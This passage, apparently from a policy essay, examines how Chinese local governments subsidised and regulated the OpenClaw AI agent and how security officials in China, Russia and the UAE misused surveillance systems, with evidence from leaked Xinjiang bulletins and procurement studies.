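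Wuxi was more careful. Anyone deploying OpenClaw there would have to certify that it works with domestic technology, to reduce supply-chain risk. Cloud platforms would have to give the agent the fewest permissions it needs, keep it out of folders with sensitive data and hold regular exercises in which testers attack the system. These are mostly security measures, but limiting permissions also limits the damage if an agent misunderstands an instruction. Alongside these requirements, the Wuxi government (2026) advertised rewards of up to 5 million yuan for advances in robots and smart inspection.

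Changshu planned to subsidize companies that certify the safety of OpenClaw add-ons, based on the amount and quality of their work. This is a rare case of a local government offering to pay for control. Whether it works would depend on how the city judges quality, which is harder to measure than the number of certificates.

Two more districts, in Hangzhou and Nanjing, soon published drafts. In *China's OpenClaw push*, a note for the consultancy Sinolytics, Cheng (2026) counts six such drafts in one week and finds their measures nearly identical. Local governments used to compete for companies and jobs. According to the note, they now compete for active agents and the computing power those agents use, both of which are easy to count.

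### The warnings

On March 10, China's national cyber emergency team, CNCERT, warned that OpenClaw's default security settings were "extremely fragile" (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*). CNCERT works under the CAC, according to Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026), so the warning came from one of the agencies behind the 2025 guidelines.

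CNCERT mostly described security problems. Malicious add-ons could steal keys or install back doors, and attackers could exploit publicly known flaws. But it also touched on human override, warning that the agent might misread an instruction and delete emails or important production data. According to Global Times' *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (2026), the team advised users to tighten network controls, manage passwords and keys better, check where add-ons came from and install updates, but it didn't tell them to stop using OpenClaw.

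State employees got stricter instructions. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported on March 11 that government agencies and state-owned firms, including the largest banks, had received notices in recent days against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Several had to report existing installations to their superiors for security checks and possible removal. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reported that some employees also couldn't install it on personal phones that used the company network. The industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines the same week, and the central bank warned about AI in finance (Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*).

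Longgang carried on, holding an OpenClaw conference on March 14 with Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, whose engineers installed the agent for visitors free of charge. Moonshot, Tencent, Huawei and others had already released their own versions, which run on Chinese language models and process data on domestic servers or the user's own machine. These arrangements should address many of Beijing's worries about data leaving the country, but they don't stop an agent from deleting the wrong file.

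On March 22, CNCERT and an industry association published advice for users, companies, cloud providers and developers. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that many installations were directly exposed to the public internet.

It is unclear whether Longgang ever adopted its measures, and the draft leaves the start date blank. But local governments kept proposing subsidies of this kind. In April, the Beijing government's *关于北京城市副中心支持数智创新OPC创新发展的若干措施*, a draft for the capital's administrative sub-centre, offered one-person companies vouchers for models and computing power. In June, the Dongcheng District government's *东城区关于支持OPC高质量发展的若干措施* proposed to pay half of what such companies spend on computing or models, up to 1 million yuan, to help them use agents and other AI tools. Neither subsidy requires companies to use OpenClaw, so local governments seem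 to have moved from backing one famous product to backing agents in general.

### Did local officials ignore Beijing?

The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns* notes that regulators were already warning about the agent's access to personal data when Longgang district acted. The March 14 conference also came after CNCERT's alert and the reports of notices to state agencies. This timing can make it look as if Longgang took the money and the publicity and ignored the danger.

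But Longgang could offer its subsidies without disobeying anyone. The notices applied to state offices and state firms. The subsidies were for companies, which CNCERT had only advised to be careful. The district's draft also opens by citing AI Plus and a Shenzhen plan to make the city a leader in one-person companies. The officials who wrote it could reasonably believe they were doing what both Beijing and their direct superiors wanted. They did neglect security, but no central rule made security a condition of the subsidies.

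Futian is a harder case because the government itself was the user. On the weekend of March 7, the district launched a new version of its digital employee, known as the "Government Lobster", on a localised form of OpenClaw. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) describes how the system checks seven types of document for health permits within minutes, which used to take up to a working day, and gives staff an opinion to consider. The contractor's chief scientist, Xiao Yanghua, said it ran inside the government's network and used existing cloud security. He also praised its ability to learn and correct itself, and said departments across the country were asking for the company's products.

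Futian could probably defend this under the 2025 guidelines. They discourage districts from building their own models but encourage experiments with agents, and Futian's staff still see the agent's opinion before acting on it. It is less clear how the district reconciled the launch with the notices, since a local adaptation may or may not count as OpenClaw.

Alternatively, Beijing may have tolerated the experiments on purpose. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* judges that the central government was "tacitly allowing local experimentation" while it worried about cybersecurity. AI Plus had promised tolerance for trial and error months earlier. The government is unlikely to have wanted to stop OpenClaw, because the state-backed National Supercomputing Internet platform gave each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens (the units of text in which providers measure use) for two weeks and offered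 a low price afterwards.

Outsiders, however, cannot easily tell deliberate tolerance from different agencies doing different jobs. The planning agency coordinates AI Plus and wants adoption, while CNCERT looks for vulnerabilities. A government that lets districts experiment to learn from them would want to know how many agents had deleted files or leaked data, and how the districts responded. The notices did require some state bodies to report their installations, but the purpose was to find the installations and perhaps remove them. The case for deliberate tolerance would be much stronger if Beijing also made Longgang report accidents among subsidised companies.

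### Steering companies with money

Cheng and Lim offer a different explanation, that subsidies are themselves a way of regulating. They wrote before OpenClaw existed, to challenge the idea that Beijing simply commands China's AI companies. They read company constitutions, procurement contracts, regulations, policy documents, academic work and press reports, and did case studies of companies such as Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and iFlytek. They sorted their findings by whether the state was acting as an investor, a regulator or a buyer, and didn't try to measure outcomes.

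The state owns an average of only 6.17% of each of the 15 companies that Beijing has named AI national champions. Ten of them have no recorded state equity, while the state's 41.6% stake in the surveillance company Hikvision makes up almost half of the sum of all 15 percentages. Small stakes can still bring influence. State-owned China Mobile has representatives on iFlytek's board, and a fund under the Cyberspace Administration of China holds "golden shares" in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba, which are stakes of about 1% that can carry a veto over important decisions. As a buyer, the state restricts what companies may do with government data, so many of them train their products on other data.

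The argument about regulation applies most directly to OpenClaw. Beijing sets the aims, and local governments use subsidies, cheap land, tax relief and investment funds to get companies to pursue them. Shenzhen, for example, set aside up to 500 million yuan a year for developing and training AI models. Longgang's draft fits this account well, since it rewards companies for pursuing the aims of AI Plus.

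Cheng and Lim also find that local governments relax the rules for companies they want to attract. Officials may lack the technical knowledge to enforce a vague national standard, and a successful project can help their careers. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis before China had national legislation on who was liable for accidents. Baidu had more than 400 of them there by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian and people began asking about safety procedures and insurance. The delivery company Meituan started flying drones commercially in Shenzhen in 2021 but got formal approval from the national aviation regulator only in 2023.

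Companies work to keep local officials' goodwill. Cheng and Lim cite a study of 6,541 annual observations of Chinese firms, which found that firms spend more on entertainment and donations when local leadership changes. They also describe companies hiring retired officials and sponsoring events that make serving officials look good.

Their cases involve companies that got what they wanted, so they can't show how often a local government refuses a company or enforces a rule strictly. But they suggest that "alignment with central aims" is too general a phrase, because funding can align companies with one of the ruler's aims without aligning them with another. Wuhan served Beijing's aim of leading in self-driving cars while leaving questions of safety and liability for later. Longgang served the adoption target, but its draft offers companies no money for making agents easier to stop.

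This explains the OpenClaw episode better than defiance does, and is compatible with some deliberate tolerance. Wuxi's officials faced much the same targets as Longgang's, but they wrote security conditions into their draft a day before CNCERT's alert. So the incentives allowed caution, at least on paper, but didn't require it.

### Lost money and lost control

On October 9, 2026, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council published guidelines (*关于发展新质生产力的意见*) on "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth that comes from advanced technology. Under the guidelines, leading officials must have a correct understanding of political achievement, and the Party will "seriously" hold to account those who cause major losses by rushing headlong and investing blindly. Unlike the 2025 guidelines on government models, these come from the top of the Party and include consequences for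 officials.

The item on AI orders the full implementation of AI Plus and the use of AI across industries. It ends with a call for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, but attaches no penalty to that call. In a separate item on market regulation, the leadership wants stronger governance of AI, but also wants regulators to make fewer on-site inspections and rely more on data. Regulators may well learn of an outage or a wave of complaints from data, but they are less likely to learn that nobody has ever tried a system's off switch.

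The planning agency was almost certainly referring to losses from wasteful investment. Ren Zhongbao, a deputy head of department there, told reporters on October 20 that national and local authorities should study projects thoroughly to avoid blind investment and careless spending. He gave the example of overinvestment in parts of the hydrogen industry. The newspaper Yicai also reported, in *不能一哄而上，国家发改委再发声* (2026), that its research institute had found drones, flying taxis and other low-altitude aviation in 257 of 291 published city development plans, compared with 23 in the previous round.

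So the threat is about lost money, but its wording is loose enough that investigators could perhaps use it against an official whose hastily installed agent wiped a city's records, since that would be a major loss too. The threat could also help indirectly, because officials who expect trouble for joining every craze gain less from fast adoption, which in the multitask model leaves more effort for control.

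That effect is probably small for agents, because a system's cost is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A city that builds an unnecessary hydrogen plant or computing centre loses a large sum that auditors can calculate. OpenClaw is free, and even Longgang's largest subsidy for adopting it was 2 million yuan per company. An official can give an agent access to thousands of residents' files without spending enough to be accused of blind investment.

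## Police and security officials: surveillance used for their own ends

Police and intelligence services use surveillance every day and want it to work. They have good reason to keep outsiders out of their databases, and they want their own officers to be able to correct or overrule the software. They also want the software to be politically obedient, though not necessarily to the ruler, since a police chief gains most from a system that obeys the chief.

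These services are also harder to supervise than other delegates. A ruler can send the police to investigate a city government suspected of hiding something, but has to rely on some other service to investigate the police. That service has interests of its own, and the police may be listening to its phone calls.

Security officials have failed rulers on a large scale by using surveillance systems for their own purposes, by carrying out orders to harmful excess, and by selling access to the data.

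### Red health codes in Henan

During the Covid-19 pandemic, people in China had to show a health code, a colour on their phone that determined where they could go. A red code could keep them off trains and confine them to their homes. In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province stopped cash withdrawals after a shareholder fled, according to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site. Hundreds of depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to ask for their money, and their codes turned red.

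The city's discipline inspectors reported on June 22 that this had happened to 1,317 depositors. Only 446 had scanned a venue code in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned a Zhengzhou code that somebody sent them, according to Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code*. An outbreak in Zhengzhou could hardly justify restricting people who weren't there.

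Two members of the city's Covid headquarters made the decision, according to Shanghai Daily's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*. Feng Xianbin was deputy secretary of the Party committee that oversees the city's police and courts, and Zhang Linlin ran its Communist Youth League. Three others carried it out: an official responsible for preventing unrest, an official from the department that managed the codes, and the deputy general manager of a local big-data company. The inspectors removed Feng from his posts, demoted Zhang and gave demerits to the other three.

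Staff in Zhengzhou changed the app's result by hand, so human override worked. Security failed, because nobody stopped insiders from making the change without a valid reason. Anyone who can correct a system's results can also falsify them, unless someone else checks the corrections.

Feng and Zhang misused a public health tool, but not simply out of disloyalty. Superiors punish local officials who let protests grow, so the two were trying to achieve something their own superiors wanted. The misuse hurt Beijing, whose Covid policy depended on people trusting the app. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) write in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that the episode exposed the health code as "a switch that could be flipped for political convenience".

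City inspectors said Feng and Zhang "decided without authorisation", according to Asia Financial. The inspectors had an obvious reason not to blame anyone more senior, so we can't be sure that nobody above the two knew. The punishments didn't end the practice. Sixth Tone found red codes still appearing on depositors' phones the following month. When several thousand depositors gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch that summer, local police and men in white shirts beat many of them, according to the political scientist Patricia Thornton.

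Beijing could learn about the red codes because the victims could see them. More than a thousand people had the same complaint, and some told journalists. Most surveillance is hidden from its targets, so they don't know to complain.

### Wiretaps in Chongqing

In August 2011 Hu Jintao, then China's top leader, spoke by phone to Ma Wen, the minister of supervision, who was visiting the southwestern city of Chongqing. Special devices detected a wiretap on the call. Ansfield and Johnson (2012) reported in the New York Times article *Ousted Chinese Leader Is Said to Have Spied on Other Top Officials* that the eavesdroppers worked for Chongqing's leader, Bo Xilai, who hoped to join the top leadership the next year.

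Bo's police chief, Wang Lijun, had designed the city's bugging system. The state paid for it, with help from Beijing, as part of a wider expansion of surveillance, and its official purpose was to fight crime and keep order. The police used it against businessmen and a defence lawyer, and one political analyst told the reporters that Bo had tried to tap almost every senior leader who came to Chongqing because he wanted to know what they thought of him. Bo later discovered that Wang had been tapping him and his wife as well.

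Some of this is better supported than the rest. Nearly a dozen people with Party ties anonymously confirmed the wiretapping to Ansfield and Johnson. Some of their accounts were second-hand, and one source was repeating what a colonel had told him over dinner. Bo had just fallen from power, so his enemies had a motive to make him look dangerous. Even if the story is right, it is unclear whether Bo's people meant to record Hu or only Ma.

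The Chinese state confirmed part of this account. According to Xinhua's *Details of the trials of Wang Lijun* (2012), prosecutors accused Wang of using technical surveillance since 2010 on "a number of people", whom Xinhua did not name, either without approval or with forged approval documents. The court heard the abuse-of-power charge behind closed doors because it involved state secrets, and sentenced Wang to 15 years for this and other crimes (full list in Beijing Review, 2012). The unauthorised surveillance is therefore well established, while the tap on Hu's call is plausible but officially unconfirmed.

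The forged documents show that Chongqing required approval for wiretaps, but the man who needed the approval also ran the police. The bugging equipment was ordinary and produced more recordings than officers had time to hear. Software that transcribes and searches calls removes that limit and would make the same abuse easier.

### What the Xinjiang police app asks officers to do

Much of the damage in Xinjiang, the northwestern region where most of China's Uyghurs live, came from officials following orders, whereas Chongqing's police went beyond theirs.

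The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is the region's main predictive policing system. According to Fortune (2025), such systems search calls, payments, flights, DNA samples and even water use for signs that somebody might cause trouble. Human Rights Watch obtained the mobile app that connects officials to the platform and asked Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) reports the results. The researchers had no password and never connected to the central servers, so they learned a lot about what the app requires officers to do and much less about how the platform chooses people.

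The app treats 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many of the VPNs people use to get around censorship. It also treats avoiding the front door as suspicious. It sends officers to investigate people who use an unusual amount of electricity, whose phone has gone silent, or who buy petrol for a car registered to someone else. Much of the platform seems to consist of simple if-then rules, and Human Rights Watch doubts it is as sophisticated as the authorities claim.

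An officer handles each of these alerts. If a household has used too much electricity, the officer visits and picks a reason from a menu, such as renovation, new appliances or "no explanation". The officer then decides whether the police should investigate further, so formally a human can override the system.

But the app also monitors the officers. It records where they are when they submit a report and scores how well they complete their tasks. A supervisor can therefore see how many checks an officer has finished, but not whether the officer asked honest questions. Officials from ethnic minorities had a further reason to be careful, because the same campaign detained officials considered disloyal.

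### Ten threats among a million people

Even honest officers would have faced far more false alarms than real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a hypothetical system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is right 99% of the time. It will probably catch all ten or miss one, but it will also wrongly flag about 10,000 of the others. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat.

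If the ruler lowers the threshold for calling someone risky, the system flags more opponents but also more innocent people, who may become opponents as a result. Raising the threshold spares innocent people but misses more real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". Having people check every alert reduces false alarms, but the alerts pile up and the system loses the speed that made it attractive.

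A sufficiently accurate system would change this arithmetic, although they argue that no amount of computing power can. If a system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, there would be about ten false alarms for ten real threats, which a police force could handle. Their other arguments give better reasons to doubt that a system will become that accurate. People stop doing whatever gets them flagged, so past data is a poor guide to their future behaviour. Officials also distort the data, reporting few incidents when their superiors want stability and many threats when they want vigilance.

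Better software wouldn't necessarily help anyway, because the officer's incentives matter more than the system's accuracy. Suppose that a flagged person is a threat with probability *r*. Letting a real threat go costs the officer *L*, and detaining an innocent person costs the officer *c*. An officer who cares only about these costs will detain the person if

rL > (1 − r)c

When *r* is one in a thousand, *L* has to be about a thousand times as large as *c* before detention makes sense. This protects the innocent only if someone punishes wrongful detention. If nobody does, *c* is zero, and the officer will detain everyone who is flagged, however unlikely they are to be dangerous. Raising *r* to one in ten wouldn't change the decision. Wrongful detentions crowd the camps and create lasting hatred, but this harms the ruler rather than the officer. If the officer has a quota to fill, *c* is negative,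 because detaining an innocent person also earns credit.

### From flags to quotas

Leaked documents show roughly how this worked in June 2017. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists obtained four secret bulletins in which Xinjiang's Party leadership told local officials how to use the platform. The Chinese government called the leak "pure fabrication and fake news", but James Mulvenon, an expert in authenticating classified Chinese documents, found that the leaked documents matched the official templates completely.

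Bulletin no. 14, in ICIJ's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2019), covers one week in southern Xinjiang. The platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and officials sent 15,683 of them (64%) to internment camps, which the bulletin calls education and training.

| Prefecture | People flagged | Sent to camps | Share sent to camps | Criminally detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
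| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | 68% | none listed |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 75% | 542 |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 | 28% | 85 |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 55% | 79 |

The figures are not perfectly reliable. For example, the four counts of flagged people add up to 200 more than the bulletin's total. But the difference between Hotan and Kizilsu is far too large to be an addition error. Either the platform flagged different sorts of people in the two prefectures, or local officials had real freedom to decide what a flag meant. Officials in Kizilsu put about as many people under "preventative surveillance" as they sent to camps.

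The instructions favoured detention. Another bulletin covered the 1.8 million Uyghurs who used Zapya, a file-sharing app. Officials were to investigate them "one by one" and send anyone they couldn't clear to "concentrated training", according to ICIJ's *How China Targets Uighurs 'One by One' for Using a Mobile App*. To let somebody go, an officer had to rule out suspicion, which is nearly impossible to do for a stranger in one visit.

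An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that the police at first arrested people who had spread terrorist videos, funded a militant group or joined riots. Later, the official said, every locality had a quota for arrests, "and so we began to arrest people randomly". The police arrested people who drank, argued with their neighbours or seemed lazy, and accused them of extremism. The interview appears in Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020).

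This account comes from one anonymous witness, but others describe the same thing. In 2017 a village police officer in Hotan told reporters that his superiors had ordered his department to detain 40% of the local population. His village had sent 82 people to camps, which he admitted fell short of expectations, but he said that, compared with other districts in the township, "we have the best rate in achieving our target" (Radio Free Asia's *Nearly Half of Uyghurs in Xinjiang's Hotan Targeted For Re-Education Camps*). Party secretaries had long competed over economic growth in much the same way.

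The platform supplied names to fill the quotas and reasons for the detentions. In 2020, Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. It includes a woman the platform had flagged for "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number, which was her sister's. The authorities listed terrorism or extremism as the reason for about a tenth of the detentions, and accused none of those people of violence.

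### What happened to human checking

Bulletin no. 14 already complained that officials were checking people carelessly. Some of the flagged people had moved away, some had died while other people were still using their papers, and some were students or public officials and therefore "difficult to handle". In response, the bulletin described the people whom officials couldn't check as "risks within risks" and told local leaders to supervise the work personally. Zhu Hailun, the region's security chief, added a handwritten note asking for more intense examinations and quick results.

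The official whom Human Rights Watch interviewed said that by 2019 he and his colleagues rarely marked anybody as suspicious. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they would visit him and ask whether he had been working in the fields and hadn't gone anywhere. When he said yes, they entered that in the app and left. The official said they had too many tasks to take them all seriously, and that "nobody is doing this work properly".

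So the same officials had gone from arresting people at random to clearing almost everyone, and their checks didn't separate dangerous people from harmless ones in either period. The multitask model from earlier predicts this, since superiors could count arrests and completed forms but couldn't judge the quality of the questions. A person reviewed the machine's decisions every time, so a regulator who checked only for human review would have missed the problem.

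The quotas also mattered more than the software. According to Zhang Yabo, a former police officer in Hotan, local authorities in southern Xinjiang again had to meet strict detention targets in early 2023, this time for stays of up to 15 days. Officials met the targets by searching the past ten years of residents' lives for offences such as missing a flag-raising ceremony or owning dumbbells. His account appears in *Xinjiang's Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended*, a Foreign Policy article by the researcher Adrian Zenz, reprinted by QOSHE.

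### Did the leadership get what it wanted?

This may not be a failure of delegation. The official slogan in Xinjiang was that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Human Rights Watch concluded that catching real terrorists was not a central goal of the platform. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ICIJ that the apparent randomness was deliberate, because people are more afraid when they can't tell what is forbidden. If the leadership wanted a frightened population, wrongful detentions served that purpose, and the calibration dilemma hardly arises.

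That explains a good deal, but not everything. In 2018 the minister of public security, Zhao Kezhi, noted that the campaigns had detained many more people than the camps had room for. Zenz told Newsweek that local officials had reason to detain too many people, even if it made them look overzealous, because they risked being blamed for an attack if they detained too few. Zhang Yabo says county officials in Hotan hid the numbers from their superiors in 2019 because they feared that so many detainees would make their county look unstable. They would have had no reason to hide the numbers if the leadership had ordered exactly this many detentions.

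The Covid lockdowns offer a comparison, which Zenz also draws. Local officials had a strong incentive to be too strict, since an outbreak would end their careers and an unnecessary lockdown wouldn't. In November 2022 people protested in several cities, some holding blank sheets of paper, and Beijing abandoned most of the restrictions on December 7. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings "threshold whiplash". They trace the protests partly to grievances over health codes and lockdowns, though economic strain also pushed Beijing to change course. Uyghurs in 2017 couldn't protest without risking being sent to a camp, so the leadership faced far less pressure to correct its officials.

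### Police data for sale in Moscow

The failures so far involved officials who wanted something from their superiors or rivals, but some officials only want money. Moscow police used facial recognition cameras to identify Nikolay Glukhin, who had staged a one-man protest on the metro in 2019. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that this violated his privacy, but by then Russia no longer recognised the court. Police could use the same cameras to find other people for paying customers.

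In 2020 Anna Kuznetsova, a volunteer with the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, contacted a seller on the messaging app Telegram. She sent photographs of herself and paid 16,000 roubles, about $200. About two weeks later she received a list of places where the cameras had matched her face during the previous month. Investigators later suspected two police officers. The system had worked as designed, because people with official access had searched for a face and found it, but they did it for a stranger who could have been a stalker.

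Russians call this trade *probiv*, roughly "looking someone up". Its sellers have included police officers, bank clerks and phone company employees, and it covers passports, call records and flights as well as faces. For years it mostly hurt ordinary people. Then in December 2020 journalists from Bellingcat, The Insider, Der Spiegel and CNN used leaked phone and travel records, which the state had collected to watch its citizens, to name officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The officers had secretly followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before his poisoning.

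The state has since become much stricter. A new article of the criminal code, in force since December 2024, punishes illegal trade in personal data with up to ten years in prison in the most serious cases, and the police have gone after look-up services as well as individual sellers. This should raise prices and frighten off some sellers. But an officer's unjustified search is hard to spot among thousands of ordinary ones, and the people best placed to spot it are often the officer's colleagues. The law also threatens journalists who use leaked records, so it may appeal to the Kremlin partly because it protects the FSB from embarrassment.

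Contractors also leak data, but they are much easier for a ruler to replace than the police, and new officers would need the same access.

### Family control in the United Arab Emirates

In the United Arab Emirates, by contrast, the national security adviser chairs the country's best-known AI company, G42, which was founded in Abu Dhabi in 2018. The adviser, Tahnoon bin Zayed, is a brother of the president, Mohamed bin Zayed. The state investment fund Mubadala owns a share of G42, as do the American companies Silver Lake and Microsoft.

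This removes some of the problems found in China and Russia. Because Tahnoon heads both security and the supplier, there are no separate leaders to hide the system's faults from each other. His wealth and safety depend on his family staying in power, and he can expect to still be around in twenty years. He therefore has reason to look after the system, as the franchisee looks after a restaurant he owns, and little reason to sell a camera search for $200.

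But Tahnoon relies on engineers and police officers, many of them foreigners, who can cut corners or sell data as easily as any other employees. Combining the two jobs also removes a useful critic. A security service that buys from an independent company can complain about a faulty product or refuse to pay, but a G42 engineer who finds a dangerous fault has nobody outside the chairman's reach to tell. Some of the pressure for security has come from abroad. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, mainly because the US government was worried about it.

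Relatives are also the people most able to replace a ruler. In 1922 and again in 1926, a member of the Al Nahyan family killed his brother, the ruler of Abu Dhabi, and took his place. In 1966 Zayed, the father of Mohamed and Tahnoon, replaced his own brother without bloodshed, with British help and the family's support. A foreign intelligence service that steals a database can't take the ruler's place, but a brother can, because most officials would go on obeying the family.

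There is no public evidence that Tahnoon has used G42 against the president, and the brothers have worked closely for decades. The next succession may be more difficult. In March 2023 Mohamed made his son Khaled crown prince of Abu Dhabi, passing over his brothers, and made Tahnoon a deputy ruler. Because Tahnoon controls the country's intelligence and its main AI company, he may be an excellent protector for Khaled as a new ruler, or the greatest threat to him. Mohamed could reduce the danger by giving Khaled a separate surveillance system, much as a ruler in Egorov and Sonin's model can appoint two deputies to check each other. But Khaled and Tahnoon would then each have a reason to hide their own system's faults from the other and to watch the other's staff.

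## Surveillance contractors: what police contracts pay for

More than a thousand companies have sold facial-recognition technology to China's police, who have no single supplier like G42. Each sale has its own contract. If Beijing's wish for secure AI that people can correct has reached the companies that build it, we should see it in what the police ask for, test and pay for.

### How the police buy surveillance

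Surveillance purchases often start with a national campaign. The digital magazine ChinaFile analysed about 76,000 procurement notices for surveillance technology, dated between 2004 and May 2020. Many cite Sharp Eyes, a 2015 programme through which Beijing aimed to cover all "key public spaces" with video by the end of 2020. Local buyers chose the equipment. Police bureaus made up 65% of the buyers in about 22,000 notices of awarded contracts, according to ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy*. Most of the others were local governments, urban management offices and the Party commissions that supervise the police and courts.

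The buyer then works out what it needs. Shawan, a county in Xinjiang with about 200,000 people, published a 200-page feasibility study in 2017. Its planners counted 484 cameras, decided this fell short of the central government's requirements, and proposed 4,791. Seventy of these would have facial recognition, and 50 of those would go in mosques.

Other buyers listed specific abilities. Police in Luchuan county, in the southern region of Guangxi, wanted an algorithm that could recognise people despite wigs and fake moustaches. A police bureau in Harbin wanted software that would combine people's phone data, train tickets, hotel stays and bank transactions. Two counties in Gansu used identical words to describe a system that would give everyone it filmed a daily risk score. Somebody evidently copied the text, and officials who copy a specification may not notice what it leaves out.

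Companies bid once the notice is public. Chinese law requires agencies to publish records of the bids, but according to The New York Times' *China's expanding surveillance state* (2022), the records are scattered across web pages that are difficult to search, and they often disappear quickly. This makes it hard for outsiders to compare what a company promised with what it delivered.

The buyer has to check the finished system before accepting it. For large or complex projects, procurement law also calls for an accredited testing body. In August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province signed a contract for a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people. An inspector can easily check that requirement by counting the faces in the database, but establishing that nobody can copy them is much harder, and a test result may be out of date within two months.

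Contractors can't ignore security altogether. Under China's Multi-Level Protection Scheme, organisations must grade their computer systems by importance and have the more important ones tested regularly. A national standard in force since November 2018 also covers encryption and device authentication in public-security video networks. But the Ministry of Public Security runs the scheme, so a police bureau's own superiors are responsible for catching weaknesses in its system, and they would share the embarrassment.

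Human override appears in the tenders mainly where it helps officers in their daily work. In July 2019, the Party's law-and-order commission in Hangzhou's Xiaoshan district bought a system with room for 999 separate watch lists, each with its own alarm threshold. If one list produces too many false alarms, staff can make it less sensitive without changing the others. ChinaFile examined whom local governments want to track, why, at what cost and how well the systems work, so we can't infer from its examples how often tenders require an off switch or a way to delete a wrong match. Such terms also matter much more for an AI agent that acts by itself than for the systems of 2019, most of which recognised people and raised alarms but left the next step to an officer.

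Maintenance is usually part of the supplier's job. SenseTime told investors in 2021 that its prices depended mainly on the number and complexity of its AI models, the number and type of devices connected, the hardware and computing power, and the services for deployment and maintenance, which presumably included security repairs. Under this pricing, the company earned more when a city added cameras or models, but had no similar incentive to make the existing ones harder to hack. It did have a commercial reason to let cities retrain their models, which is part of human override, because it sold retraining as a service.

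If cameras don't work, the buyer can refuse them or withhold payment. But a data leak may be discovered years after the buyer has accepted the system, and it mostly harms the people in the database. Since November 2021, China's personal information law has allowed fines on companies of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue. When a state body breaks the law, its superiors must order it to correct the problem and discipline those responsible. A contractor therefore has more to fear from the law than a police bureau does, if somebody discovers the leak and traces it to the contractor.

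### What the ruler and the companies both gain

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that the regime and its contractors share an interest. It examines whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government suppress unrest, and whether the government's purchases help AI companies develop new products.

The researchers measured unrest using 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports around the world. They searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security bodies. They measured innovation by counting the software that each company had registered with the industry ministry.

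Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. This comparison accounts for permanent differences between prefectures and for nationwide changes over time, but something else could still cause both. For example, a fast-growing city might have more protests and more money for cameras.

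Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to isolate unrest that was unrelated to a city's plans. A thunderstorm may keep protesters at home, but there is little reason for it to affect police purchases three months later in any other way. They used a statistical procedure to select the combinations of 18 weather variables that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether people were protesting elsewhere in China on the same day. When they used only the unrest predicted this way, the effect on purchases was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38. That figure depends partly on how the procedure randomly divides the data. The median over 100 divisions was 0.24, so the simple comparison is probably the safer guide to the size of the effect.

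The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. They hired fewer officers a year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. The police probably meant to use these systems, since offices that buy technology only for show don't usually reorganise their staff around it.

Whether the systems reduced unrest is harder to establish, because the most restless places bought the most AI. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether weather that favours protest leads to less unrest where the police already own more AI. Their basic estimate, leaving out the other terms, is

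unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × weather × AI

In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in protest-friendly weather increases unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI, the same rise increases unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for the effect of unrest on purchases. The estimate is statistically significant at the 10% level, but at the usual 5% level only in some versions of the analysis.

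AI bought by bodies such as hospitals, schools and public banks had no detectable effect on unrest, and cameras without AI didn't reduce it either. These results count against the objection that well-run cities may buy a lot of technology and also have fewer protests. AI together with cameras reduced unrest more than AI alone.

Beraja and colleagues found that the companies gained too. They looked at companies whose first government contract came from the police in a prefecture with above-average unrest in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, these companies produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of almost 50%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. The companies also became three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting. They had not been growing unusually fast before the contracts.

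Winning any government contract in a tense place may explain part of this. Police contractors still produced 9.8 more products than companies whose first contract there came from a non-police body. When the researchers adjusted for company size and contract value, the gap fell to 4.0 and was no longer statistically significant. They argue that this adjustment goes too far, since money is one way a contract helps a company.

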